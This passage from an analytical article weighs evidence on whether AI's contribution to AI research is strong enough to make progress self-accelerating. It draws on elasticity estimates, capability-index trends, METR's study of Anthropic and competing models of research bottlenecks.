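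### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback already is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute. In their basic model, better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and also make AI systems more capable, which speeds up the search.

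The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own if algorithms that are 1% better make further improvements arrive more than 1% faster. Suppose the direct effect of better algorithms is to speed up improvements by 0.4%. If the better algorithms also make AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.8%, the total speedup is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8%, and progress gradually slows. If each 1% of capability instead speeds up research by 1.4%, the total is 1.1% and progress accelerates.

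Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. By this estimate, the feedback is too weak to sustain the acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

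At 15% per point, productivity doubles about every five points, and at 9% it doubles about every eight. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which Naam cites, METR's time horizon also doubles about every five points. To meet the threshold, researchers must therefore become roughly twice as productive each time the time horizon doubles.

Both percentages could easily be wrong. Reports of how much AI helps engineers have often been too high, as METR's first trial with programmers showed, so the true figure may be below 9%. But an average over the period since coding agents launched may understate how much the newest models help. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

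Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of only about 1.7 (15/9), though the two estimates come from different models and may not measure quite the same thing. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

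Much of his evidence concerns what AI can do without help. On OpenAI's real research tasks, agents working alone succeeded only 86% of the time even on those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon run a whole laboratory, but it is weaker evidence that AI can't speed up research when people are involved.

Chan, Winter and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this claim on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, so it is not independent support. They are also more optimistic about how large an AI workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and agents on RE-Bench used about 500,000 tokens for eight hours of work, so they estimate that the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty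 range of 2 million to 200 million.

That assumes expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Forethought describes a less favourable case in which AI must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Even a workforce of 20 million would have to wait for training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of how much this would slow progress.

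### What the capabilities index shows

If the feedback were already strong, AI capabilities should be rising faster than before. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 show the best score on its public index rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (167 in September 2026), the score rose by about 16 points a year, which is close enough to the 14-point average that it is hard to call the difference an acceleration.

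At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's rule of thumb implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. A straight line on the index can therefore accompany exponential growth on another measure. Ord gives the example of chess, where a program's rating may rise in a straight line while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The steady slope is evidence against a recent change in pace, but it doesn't show whether the underlying growth is linear or exponential.

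The slope also doesn't show what it cost to maintain. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, some of AI's help may have gone into keeping the pace steady. Companies could also have kept it steady by buying more computing power, with little help from AI.

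METR's study suggests that the rate of progress at Anthropic has changed. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could be interpreted as showing a single jump, with Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. The unreleased models in METR's study make that interpretation much harder to defend. Epoch AI's public index would miss such an acceleration as long as a company did not release its best models.

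The cause of the acceleration is still in dispute. METR attributes most of it to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Both could be right, because that spending also covers experiments and running the company's own agents. The essay also quotes Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

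None of these rates is close to a generation a day. At 14 points a year, six months of progress is seven points, and a company would have to gain that much every day. At twice the public trend, it would gain about 0.08 points a day, which is probably too little to detect.

### Why the same evidence persuades neither side

New data may not settle which of the assumptions described in CSET's workshop report is right. Suppose the company with the 180-day cycle now finishes a model in 90 days. That result could fit both the view that AI speeds up every part of the cycle and the view that it speeds up only the labour.

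| | AI speeds up everything | AI speeds up only labour |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle before AI | 120 days of labour, 60 of waiting | 120 days of labour, 60 of waiting |
| Cycle now | 60 days of labour, 30 of waiting | 30 days of labour, 60 of waiting |
| Cycle after a further tenfold gain | 9 days | 63 days |

Both observers can explain the 90 days, so the measurement gives neither a reason to change their mind. The first would also take Claude's 80% share of merged code as evidence that automation is advancing quickly, while the second would take the steady slope of the public index as evidence that writing code was never the main constraint.

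Recording labour and waiting separately would help more than measuring the total again. If waiting had fallen from 60 days to 30, the second observer would have to explain why, but the drop still wouldn't prove that waiting could fall to a few hours. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a runaway without strong assumptions about what happens later.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would help show whether computing or human judgement is holding back progress. METR examined possible bottlenecks at Anthropic, and according to Infobae, METR's understanding of them changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted that analysis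 from the public report.
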